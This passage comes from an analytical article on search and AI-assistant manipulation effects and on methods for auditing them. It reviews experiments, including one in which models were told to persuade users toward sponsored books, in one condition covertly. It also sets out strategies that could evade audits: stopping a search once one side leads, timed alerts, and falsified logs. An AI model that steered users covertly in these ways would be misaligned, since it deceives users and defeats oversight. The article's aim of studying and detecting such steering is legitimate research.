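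People often misread the relative figure as the share of voters who changed their minds. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 result as shifting the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters, but the net shift was under 19% in the largest American experiment and under 4% in India.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig explains where the 20% and 80% figures come from. She points out that the overall rise in India was 10.6%, and that it reached 19.8% only after the researchers dropped 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a real manipulator would not show biased rankings to such people. But some participants change their answers by chance, in both directions. If 50 people drifted towards a candidate and 50 drifted away, leaving out the second group would make it look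 as if the rankings had won over 50 people. The 80% is the relative rise among moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. They were one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and some subgroup will always look extreme.

Zweig also objects that the paper did not use the control group as a baseline. In the US online experiment, the control group moved 6 points towards Gillard, so the pages as a whole seem to have helped her. This drift probably explains some of the gap between the 25 points Gillard gained from the list favouring her and the 13 Abbott gained from his. It barely affects the average of the two gains, because it raises hers and lowers his by about the same amount.

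Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn by multiplying vote manipulation power by the share of voters who are online and undecided. Zweig rejects this formula because the measure counts the effect twice, but counting twice is correct for a winning margin, since each person who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. Suppose 8% of the electorate is online and undecided, and splits evenly between two candidates, 4 points each. If biased rankings raise one candidate's support in this group by 25%, the split becomes 5 to 3, a margin of 2 points, as the formula predicts. The estimate also assumes that an effect measured minutes after a laboratory search would last until election day. That is doubtful, and Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may be short-lived.

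So the effect was real, and it was large for unfamiliar candidates. The last column of the table has the figures an auditor needs to estimate how many decisions a ranking could change.

### Warnings, other topics and repeated searches

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the US online experiment, this time using the 2015 British election, and tested whether warnings help. Their three experiments had 3,600 participants in total. Without a warning, the relative rise in support was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. If support started about level, that is again a rise of a little under 20 percentage points.

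In the second experiment, a banner above the results showed which candidate the ranking favoured, and the rise shrank to 22.1%. In the third, a mark beside each result also showed which candidate that result favoured, and the rise shrank to 13.8%. These participants spent more time on lower results, with a jump at the 16th, the first to favour the other candidate. People who had read an explicit warning about the bias and seen every result labelled still moved towards the candidate the ranking favoured.

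Only alternating the results, one for David Cameron and then one for Ed Miliband, removed the effect. The alternating list was still slightly biased because one of them had to come first. It scored -0.39 for ranking bias on a scale from -5 to 5, compared with -2.86 and 2.83 for the two biased lists.

The warnings also reveal a flaw in how these studies measure awareness. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything about the results had "bothered" them, and counted as aware those who then used words such as "biased" or "slanted". By this measure, 8.1% were aware without a warning and only 21.5% with the banner, even though everyone with a biased list had a message on the screen saying so. Many people must have known about the bias without being bothered enough to write about it. The 2015 paper's report that nobody showed awareness of the masked ranking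 therefore doesn't show that nobody noticed the bias.

Noticing the bias did not protect people either. Among those who saw no warning in 2017, the relative rise was 67.9% for people who mentioned bias and 36.8% for the rest. Epstein and Robertson had found a similar pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take the slant as a sign of which candidate is better. That is possible, but noticing was not randomly assigned, and the people who noticed may have read more closely and so taken in more of the one-sided material. Among people who saw the banner, those who mentioned bias shifted slightly less than the others.

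The effect also occurs outside elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The number who agreed with the view their search results favoured rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. On AI, it rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points. The researchers used no mask this time, and 38.2% of the AI group noticed the bias.

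On an 11-point scale, people who saw the list against AI moved 1.6 points towards its side, while people who saw the list in favour of AI moved only 0.37 points towards its side. The control group also moved slightly against AI. As with Gillard and Abbott, how far a ranking moves people depends partly on how persuasive the top pages are.

Real users search more than once. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, gave people up to three similarly biased searches about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The relative rise was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. The second search added 5.9 points and the third added 2.4, so it would be wrong to multiply the effect of one search by the number of searches a person makes in a year. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, which may be why the rise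 after one search was so much lower than 37.1%.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems because Epstein is an author of all of them and they share a mock search engine and a basic design. Even in the newer papers, some of the data is old. The 2024 paper's AI and fracking experiments ran in March 2016, and the 2025 paper's search experiment ran in May 2016. The researchers did not preregister the May experiment, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance. None of this makes the results wrong, but they describe how people used a list of links a decade ago.

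### Two thousand people choose a book

A more recent test with AI assistants found that position had much less influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

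The system promoted a random fifth of the books. Promoted books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and about 20% of participants would have chosen one without any promotion.

In two conditions, the researchers promoted books only through their position. The search page moved the two promoted books to the top of each page of ten. In the chat version, the assistant showed its suggestions in a swipeable row, with the promoted book first and its ordinary catalogue description underneath. In the other three conditions, the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose promoted books. In one of these they added "Sponsored" labels and a warning, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

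| Condition | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, position only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, position only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position on the search page made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18.3% to 26.5%, so there may have been no effect or one of up to about 6 points. Position in the chat had an effect of about 7 points over the baseline. The gap between the two conditions could easily be chance, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 points. So the experiment doesn't show whether first place has a larger effect in a chat than on a search page.

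Persuasion through the model's wording had a far larger effect, about 41 points over the baseline. The model praised promoted books, tied them to the user's stated tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. It added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Across conversations, these caveats and flat descriptions predicted the user's choice better than praise for the promoted book. This is a correlation, since the models chose when to use each tactic. Outright false claims were rare. Much of this wording would pass a fact-check, but an auditor could catch it by comparing how an assistant describes different products. That comparison would find nothing in the chat condition that used position alone, because the descriptions of promoted and other books were indistinguishable in style.

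Users were very bad at detecting any of it. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who had were asked to name the promoted books. The accuracy score is the share of the named books that were promoted, with zero for people who reported no bias. With persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were correct. On the search page, only 24.4% of the books named by people who reported bias were correct, hardly better than picking at random. Dividing the average score for all searchers by 24.4% suggests that about 12% of them reported bias. A provider or regulator who waits for complaints would learn little about biased ordering.

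Labels did not help much either. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and even with a warning and a visible label, most participants scored poorly at identifying promoted books. After the researchers explained everything and again offered the choice between the book and a dollar, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions, 3.2 points in the chat with position only, and hardly at all on the search page.

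### Why order moved voters more than shoppers

Part of the disagreement between the two lines of research comes from comparing relative changes with percentage-point changes. An increase from 20% to 26.8% is a relative increase of 34%, close to the 37.1% from the US online experiment. On the same scale, persuasion by the assistant tripled the number of people who chose a promoted book. In percentage points, the effect of position was 2 to 7 points for books, about 19 for Australian politicians and about 4 for Indian ones.

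A real difference remains, and the most obvious reason is that the voting experiments changed the order much more. They sorted all 30 results by side, so the first page entirely or almost entirely favoured one candidate. People didn't read far beyond it. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which used the same kind of list, participants opened only 4.25 results on average. Someone who opens the top four of 30 sorted results reads little besides one side's case. In the book experiment, a promoted book moved up one or more places, and the alternatives stayed visible beside it.

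Order could affect people in at least two ways. They might read every document but give more weight to the first, which would mean that order matters in itself. Or they might weigh everything they read equally but read only what is near the top, which would be an effect of exposure. In the second case, ranking is a form of selection in which the user, rather than the assistant, discards the rest.

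Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, ran a preregistered experiment on five debated topics to test whether the ranking of search results changes attitudes. Participants with mild opinions saw results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Their attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking, which suggests that order alone does not explain the search engine manipulation effect. In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined. This favours exposure as the explanation, but the finding needs a test of its own.

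If an item's influence depends on whether users see it, the order of five short items in an assistant's answer matters less than which five they are, because most users will see all of them. Order would matter more in a long report, in a product carousel that shows one item at a time, or when the user asks for a single recommendation and gets the top item.

Rankings also sway people less when they know the subject. In the US online experiment of 2015, the relative rise was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew a lot. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), some participants chose results that agreed with them regardless of rank, while others read opposing views and kept their opinions. Readers' tastes also limit the effect of rank, so putting a horror novel first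 does little to sway someone who wants a romance.

The effect of the stakes is harder to determine. The voters in the Australian experiments were choosing between strangers in an election that was already over, so changing their minds had no consequences. The Indian voters had an election ahead of them and changed their minds much less, but they also knew the candidates, and we can't tell from the experiment which reason mattered. The book buyers expected to receive the book they chose, but about two thirds of them preferred a dollar to it, so they can't have cared very much. People choosing a pension plan may be harder to sway than voters or book buyers because more depends on the choice, or easier because they know less about pensions than about books.

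Real rankings are also rarely as lopsided as the experimental ones. Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026), in *Bias or Balance?*, collected the top ten Google and Bing results in Germany for 38 questions related to the 2024 European election. Five students judged whether each page agreed with a political statement, disagreed or was neutral, and the majority decided. Most pages on both engines were rated neutral. The students often disagreed, so the labels are rough, but a typical first page was clearly nothing like six results in a row for one party. The voting experiments estimate what a search engine could do if somebody sorted its results by side, rather than what ordinary rankings do. Measuring that requires trials that re-rank results on live platforms.

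### When the answer replaces the list

An assistant's answer can have more influence than the order of a list, because it puts one account ahead of everything else. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, a box with an answer above the search results cut the number of results people opened from 4.25 to 3.35. The relative rise in votes went from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied the extracts that search engines display at the top of a page. On topics such as school uniforms, some users adopted whatever position the extract presented and repeated its reasoning when explaining their view.

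The 2025 study of repeated exposure also included a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. One biased reply raised support for the favoured side by 72.1% in relative terms, and further replies brought the increase to 98.6%. If support started about evenly split, nearly everyone ended up on the favoured side. Search results had raised support by only 22.6% after three rounds. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and materials, but a list of search results, unlike a spoken reply, lets people open pages that support the other side.

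The most direct evidence on biased AI search comes from *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026), a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Many Americans have no firm opinion on this system. Participants received AI search results that either favored or opposed it, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The slant of the results strongly affected participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect.

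This experiment varied the content of the results but not their order, so an auditor can use it to assess the influence of one-sided content but not of rank. It also helps identify who is at risk. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both the slant and the flattery, as one would expect from the experiments on familiar candidates. People who believed that machines are generally accurate and objective were more affected by the slant. Those who already trusted AI were less affected by it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust makes users easy to influence.

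## Timing: when information arrives and when the search stops

An assistant can show everything it read, in a neutral order, and still influence a decision through timing. By deciding when to stop searching, it determines what there is to show. It may also choose whether the user learns something before forming an opinion, an hour before a deadline, or after the purchase.

### Stopping while ahead

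Suppose an assistant reads documents about mattresses A and B one at a time, and each document is equally likely to favour either. It reads at most ten, but stops as soon as more of them favour A than B. It then reports on everything it has read.

Half of these searches end after one document, because that document favours A. If the first one favours B, the assistant reads on, and A can take the lead at the third, fifth, seventh or ninth document. A gets ahead at some point in 772 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten documents.

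| | Stops when A leads | Always reads ten |
|---|---|---|
| A ahead at the end | 75.4% | 37.7% |
| Tied | 4.1% | 24.6% |
| B ahead at the end | 20.5% | 37.7% |
| Average number of documents read | 4.2 | 10 |
| Average number for A minus number for B | 0 | 0 |
| Average evidence score of a report | 0.49 | 0 |

The stopping rule exactly doubles the share of reports that favour A. If a sequence ends with A ahead after ten documents, switching the side of every document after the one that first gave A the lead produces an equally likely sequence in which A led at some point but not at the end. The assistant that always reads ten documents reports a lead for A only in the original sequence, while the one that stops early reports a lead in both.

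The average difference in counts stays at zero because each new document is as likely to favour B as A, whatever came before it. Three quarters of the searches stop as soon as A is ahead by one document. In the other quarter, A never gets ahead and B leads by 3.1 documents on average, which cancels out A's leads.

An auditor who pooled the documents from thousands of these reports would therefore count as many for B as for A and find no skew. Scoring each report separately and then averaging the scores gives 0.49. The second method is closer to what users experience, because each user reads only one report.

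Stopping a search early is milder than hiding documents, because a careful reader who learns that a report is based on one document will give it little weight. But if the assistant tells users only that most of what it found favours A, that statement is true in 75% of cases and much more persuasive than it should be.

The size of the effect depends on the stopping rule. If the assistant waits until A leads by two documents, 55% of reports favour A, and if it waits for a lead of three, 43% do. A larger reading limit raises the share because A has more chances to get ahead. With a limit of 100 documents and a required lead of one, 92% of reports favour A. An assistant that stops when *either* side leads by two also reads very little, but its reports favour A and B equally often. An auditor should therefore look for searches that end sooner after evidence favouring A than after evidence favouring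 B. In the original example, the search ends after one document if the first document favours A, and after an average of 7.3 if the first favours B.

Research agents often stop early. Xiao and colleagues let agents built on two fairly small models read for up to ten rounds, but the agents stopped after about five on average. The effect of stopping on the balance of evidence was barely consistent across three runs of the same question, scoring 0.10 on a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for the effect of which documents the agent chose. That looks more like noise than a consistent preference for one side, so a few runs of one question reveal little about a stopping rule.

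### How a small lean grows

In the example, each document was independent of the ones before it. In a real search, early findings influence later queries, so one page in favour of A tends to lead to more.

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the assistant has found *a* documents for A and *b* for B, and the chance that the next one favours A is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). The first document is equally likely to favour A or B. If it favours A, the second has a 2/3 chance of favouring A too, and if both do, the third has a 3/4 chance. After ten documents, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so 55% of searches end with at least eight documents on one side, compared with 11% if each document were independent and equally likely to favour either side.

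This rule favours neither product, so the skew averages out to zero over many questions. But whoever controls the first document has a lot of influence over the result. If that document always favours A, an average of seven of the ten documents favour A, and the average evidence score is 0.4. If the documents were independent, fixing the first one would produce an average score of only 0.1. A provider could steer only the first query, and each later query would look like a sensible follow-up.

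Real searches stay close to where they began. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 logged searches by a research agent. Consecutive queries in a search had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.24 for queries from different searches. On average, 7.6 of the ten results were new at the second query, and 3.9 were new from the eighth onwards. Some repetition is natural, because the queries concern the same question.

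Early findings also change what the agent searches for later. Xiao and colleagues gave a public research agent the same documents in two opposite orders, keeping the first query and the random draws identical. By the fourth search, the two runs were sending different queries in 63.9% of pairs. This shows that early evidence redirects a search, but not how often it leads to more evidence for the same side.

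Committing too early to one direction is a known cause of failure. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs to their first fatal mistake. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, began while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a broader test of assistants. The risk seems greatest when many starting points look reasonable, as when someone asks which pension plan to join.

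Xiao and Yu (2026), a separate team at Amazon, tested the effect of early evidence more directly in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They asked ten models about invented people and events, so that the models had to rely on the documents. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, the rate of wrong answers rose by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. The tenth model had too many missing responses to measure the effect. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

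The models gave wrong answers for different reasons. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never answered wrongly in those 58 trials but did in 43% of the others, so its problem was stopping too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those 193. The test was harsh, since the agents could make only three searches or page openings and a typical document was 17 or 18 words long. An agent allowed more steps might recover more often.

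The initial lean can also come from the user. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because their searches found the opposing documents much less often. Three of the Claude models showed no detectable loss. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the suggested name would tend to find pages containing it. An auditor who finds a one-sided search should first check what the user said, because the result may be unintended.

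### Before or after the first judgment

An assistant also controls when the user hears something. Psychologists call it primacy when the first item has the most influence and recency when the last one does.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with product ratings in *First Impressions*. In their preregistered experiment, 278 Americans read sellers' descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and rated each product. They then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary, and rated the product again after each. Every summary had a positive and a negative version. According to the researchers' regression, a summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by 0.39 when it came after them.

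The reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second, so the summary's weaker effect in second place can't be only because it had less left to add. People apparently accept a summary when they have nothing to compare it with, and discount it once they have read real customers' reviews. They were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases the summary had moved them more but they ranked the reviews as more helpful, while they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

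Other researchers have compared advice given before people make a judgment with advice given afterwards. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave student teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases with help from a supposed AI that got the last one wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors an accurate diagnostic assistant. The table compares how people did after seeing the advice.

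| Experiment | Quality of advice | Advice first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, correct answers | Misleading | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Yan, correct answers | Good | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Agudo and colleagues, correct verdicts | Wrong | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Everett and colleagues, average score | Mostly good | 85% | 82% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The student teachers who judged first were also much less likely to copy a misleading recommendation in full (25.8% against 46.8%). The Spanish result is harder to interpret. Among the people who judged first, 66.2% had the right verdict before they saw the wrong advice and 43.2% had it afterwards, so forming an opinion first did not protect them much. But with about 75 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points, and could easily have missed a real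 benefit of 9 points.

Getting good advice early may help. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, though not significantly better overall. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, also found no overall gain from delaying advice or giving it only on request. Their AI was right 92.5% of the time, so people had little to gain from resisting it.

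Users who form an opinion before consulting the assistant may influence its answer if they share that opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their assistant to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. Together with the results on users who suggest a wrong answer, this is a reason for users to write down their first opinion where the assistant can't read it.

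All of these experiments used advice or summaries that were right or wrong, positive or negative. None varied the timing of evidence that was true but selective, which is the case an auditor of retrieval would most want to know about.

### Deadlines, alerts and late news

Early advice seems to have more influence when people are under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts revised their estimates after seeing an AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. The AI's influence appeared stronger when they were short of time. If that holds for consumers, an assistant will persuade more people by presenting its case for A shortly before an offer expires than by presenting the same case a week earlier.

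Choosing when to speak can also help the user. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gave advice only when it predicted the advice would help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with constant advice. An auditor therefore can't use constant advice as the baseline or treat every silence as suspicious.

These experiments don't measure how unprompted alerts affect decisions, such as how many more people buy a mattress because an alert reached them on the morning of a sale. Participants were already working on a decision when the advice came, whereas agents such as Muse and Dots can raise a subject the user wasn't thinking about.

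We can, though, calculate how often an agent could find a convenient moment. Suppose one new review appears each week and is equally likely to favour A or B. An agent that promises an update after ten weeks will report a lead for A 38% of the time. An agent that waits until A leads before sending an update will be able to send one within ten weeks 75% of the time, as in the stopping example. Its message can list every review published so far, so checking for missing documents would reveal nothing wrong.

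Information can also arrive too late. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling people about the promotion after they had chosen made little difference. That disclosure was about the assistant, not the product, and people could change their minds without penalty. Someone who learns of a mattress's faults after the return period ends can do even less about it.

### The times an audit needs

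To study timing, an auditor has to know when the assistant found each item, when it showed the item to the user, and when the user decided. Suppose a user buys mattress A on Wednesday at noon, and the records look like this:

| Document | Found | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| A wins a laboratory test | Monday 9:00 | Monday 9:05 |
| A has the longer guarantee | Monday 9:00 | Monday 9:05 |
| B keeps its shape for longer | Monday 9:01 | Thursday 18:00 |
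| B's owners report fewer faults | Monday 9:01 | Thursday 18:00 |

By Friday the user has seen two documents for each side, and the average evidence score is zero. When the user made the purchase, it was 1, the highest possible score. An auditor who didn't know when the purchase happened would miss this imbalance. An auditor who knew that but lacked the times in the "Found" column would see the imbalance, but couldn't rule out that the assistant found the documents for B on Thursday and passed them on at once. The full record shows that the assistant held them for more than three days, a delay that needs an explanation.

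The auditor should split "found" into two entries, one for when a document appeared in the search results and one for when the assistant opened it. Xiao and Yu needed both to tell their models apart. After a wrong suggestion from the user, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches often failed to return the opposing documents, while Qwen3-Next usually had them in its results but opened them less often. To study stopping, the auditor also needs every query in order, the limit on search length, and the point at which the assistant stopped. Statistical corrections for early stopping also require the probability of continuing at each round.

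Most of this information is in the provider's logs, if it is recorded at all. Outsiders who can only send questions and read answers can see when the assistant showed something, but not when it found it. For agents that send alerts unprompted, the log should also include the alerts they considered but didn't send, with the times, because a user who was told about every sale on product A but not those on product B can't know that B had just as many.

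The time of the decision is the hardest to determine. A receipt shows when somebody paid, but they may have decided days earlier. An opinion recorded before the assistant says anything is more useful, since it lets the auditor separate people who changed their minds from people who already agreed. Yan had such a record only for the student teachers who judged before seeing the advice, and found that misleading advice turned 10.3% of their answers from right to wrong. Those who saw the advice first had given no earlier answer to compare.

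## Comparing what was shown with what was available

The most direct way to look for skew is to compare the documents an assistant showed with those it could have shown. In the mattress example, the pool holds ten documents for A and ten for B, and the answer cites five, all for A. If the assistant had picked five documents at random, all five would be for A in 252 of the 15,504 possible draws, or about 1.6% of the time.

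The 1.6% result makes it hard to believe that the assistant picked documents at random, but it doesn't mean the assistant is 98.4% likely to be steering the user, because an honest assistant would also pick selectively, for relevance. Suppose the user asked for a quiet mattress, and only six of the twenty documents mention noise, five for A and one for B. An assistant that picks five of these six at random leaves out the one for B a sixth of the time, so the same answer now has a probability of 17%. If the six documents were split three and three, picking only documents that mention noise could not have produced five for A, and the auditor would have more reason for suspicion than the 1.6% alone gives.

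Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. If documents for A are more relevant to most questions about mattresses, a hundred answers will differ from blind draws far more clearly than one does, and the assistant may still have no hidden aim. The auditor needs a way to separate the assistant's influence from the effects of the pool and the question.

### Bias in the pool and bias in the ranking

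Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, made this separation for Twitter's search engine. They define the input bias as the average score of everything that matches a query, and the output bias as the average score of the results page, with more weight on higher results. The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias, which is what the search engine added by choosing and ordering the results.

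The output bias is the mean of the average scores for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on. In a list of five, this gives the first item 46% of the weight and the fifth only 4%. An answer with three documents for A followed by two for B scores 0.74, but the same five documents score -0.43 if the two for B come first. The mattress pool averages zero, so these are also the ranking biases. Such steep weights suit a long page of links better than a five-item answer, which most people read to the end.

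Every ten minutes for a week in December 2015, the researchers collected the top 20 results for 25 queries about the US presidential primaries. They also collected the 8.2 million tweets that contained those queries. They scored each tweet from -1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic) by estimating its author's politics from the accounts the author followed. The table shows six of the queries.

| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
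|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | -0.40 | -0.31 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | -0.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the strong Democratic lean in the search results for Sanders came from the people tweeting about him, but an auditor who saw only the results page might blame Twitter's ranking. For Bush, the ranking reversed the lean of the input. In the last two rows, the ranking pushed two versions of the same search in opposite directions. This matters for assistants because they usually word their own queries.

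The researchers then ranked the same tweets by number of retweets alone. For the Bush query, this gave a ranking bias of -0.46, close to Twitter's -0.40, and the two figures were similarly close for most other queries. A rule that takes no account of politics can therefore produce a large political skew, so a ranking bias by itself is poor evidence of steering.

Labeling tweets by their authors' politics is imprecise, since a Democrat's joke about Trump counts as Democratic content. When crowd workers judged the tweets themselves, their labels matched the authors' politics about three quarters of the time or more for strongly partisan tweets, but hardly at all for mildly partisan ones.

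Deciding what counts as the input is harder when the method is applied to an assistant. If the assistant searches for "A long-term reliability", the pages that come back already favour A. An auditor who treats those pages as the input will mistake the query's slant for input bias and miss that the assistant introduced it. To avoid this, the auditor has to build the pool of available pages from the user's question, without using the assistant's queries.

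### Estimating the pool average from what the assistant read

An auditor can read and score twenty documents, but a pool may contain thousands. Xiao and colleagues propose a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction, which estimates the pool's average evidence score from the few documents the assistant opened. Subtracting this estimate from the average score of the opened documents gives an estimate of the skew.

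The method begins before the search, when a statistical model predicts the evidence score of every document in the pool. Once the assistant has searched, the auditor scores only the documents it opened and notes how far off each prediction was. These errors serve to correct the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)]

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of search steps. For each opened document, p is the probability that the assistant would pick it at that step, and s is the probability that the search would get that far. Dividing by p gives more weight to documents that the assistant was unlikely to pick, because each of them represents others that it passed over. Dividing by s corrects for searches that stopped early. For example, if a search had a 50% chance of reaching its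 fourth step, any document opened there counts double.

Suppose the model predicts zero for all twenty mattress documents and the assistant takes five steps. At each step it has an 8% chance of picking each document for A and a 2% chance of picking each document for B, and it may pick the same one twice. On average, four fifths of the documents it opens favour A, so their average score is 0.6. In the correction, each document for A counts as 1/(20 × 0.08), or 0.625, and each document for B as -1/(20 × 0.02), or -2.5. A run that opens four for A and one for B gives (4 × 0.625 − 2.5)/5 = 0, which is the true pool average.

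Only 41% of runs turn out this way. Another 33% open only documents for A and give an estimate of 0.625, while 20% open three for A and two for B and give -0.625. The estimate is right on average but often far off in a single run. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, about 55% in their main medical tests and half in their test of a public agent. This makes the estimate steadier but no longer exactly right on average.

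They prove that the full correction is right on average under three conditions:

- The predictions are final before the search begins.
- The probabilities in the log are the ones the system really used.
- Every document has some chance of selection at every step, and every step has some chance of happening.

The predictions don't have to be good, since bad ones only make the estimate noisier.

Commercial assistants are unlikely to meet the other two conditions. An assistant typically opens the pages its model ranks highest, and nobody records how likely it was to open a different one. Xiao and colleagues knew the probabilities because they built the part of the system that picked documents and made it choose at random with known odds. In one experiment, the model recommended whether to stop, and the software converted this recommendation into a probability of 75% or 10% and used it to decide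 at random. An assistant that always stops once A is ahead, as in the earlier example about timing, breaks the third condition because the later steps have no chance of happening. The company under audit also supplies the logs, and it could record false probabilities if it were steering its users.

### When the assistant can't reach part of the pool

Some documents may have no chance of being selected, perhaps because the assistant never opens pages from certain sites. Reweighting can't recover what those documents contain, so Xiao and colleagues report an interval instead of a single estimate.

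Suppose six of the twenty mattress documents, or 30%, are on sites the assistant never opens. The 14 it can reach are the ten for A and four of those for B, so their scores add up to 6. The pool average would be (6 − 6)/20, or 0, if the other six all favoured B, and (6 + 6)/20, or 0.6, if they all favoured A. In general, if ρ is the unreachable share and the reachable documents average θ, the pool average lies between (1 − ρ)θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ + ρ. This interval is 2ρ wide, which is 0.6 here.

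An answer with five documents for A has an average score of 1, so its skew is between 0.4 and 1. The auditor can still report a skew of at least 0.4 without knowing anything about the six missing documents. In this pool, all six favour B and the true skew is 1, so the lower bound of 0.4 understates it by more than half.

As the unreachable share grows, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. In one simulation the assistant could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The interval contained the true pool average in all 16,000 cases, but it typically covered about 96% of the scale.

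### How accurate the estimates were

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on two collections in which they already knew every document's score. The first, MS2, comes from medical reviews. They used 200 questions with 3,169 studies and had two open models search each pool under three orderings, for 1,200 runs of four steps each. For the second test, they connected a public research agent, Open Deep Research, to documents on 36 debate topics and ran it 216 times. The main results for this agent use the first two documents it picked. The table gives the average error on the scale from -1 to 1.

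| Estimate of the pool average | Medical questions | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents opened | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Predictions with the full correction | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| Predictions with part of the correction | 0.158 | 0.229 |

Compared with averaging the opened documents, the method reduced the error by 9% on the medical questions and 60% for the public agent. The predictions alone, which don't use the search, achieved 97% of the reduction for the public agent, so using the search added little. On the medical questions, the full correction did worse than averaging the opened documents, even though it is the version that theory shows to be right on average.

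The method did more to reduce the effect of document order on the estimate. When supporting documents came first instead of opposing ones, the average of the opened documents changed by 0.24 on the medical questions and 0.58 for the public agent, while the corrected estimate changed by 0.15 and 0.07. But any estimate that relies heavily on advance predictions will be stable, so the researchers also compared their method with a simpler one that moves the average of the opened documents towards a fixed prediction. At equal accuracy, their method was more stable in 10 of 28 settings, with no detectable difference in the other 18. At equal stability, it was more accurate in 3 settings and less accurate in 10.

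The method did worse in a longer test on the debate topics, with up to ten searches per run. Its average error was 0.310, compared with 0.279 for giving every topic the same score, the average from a separate set of topics.

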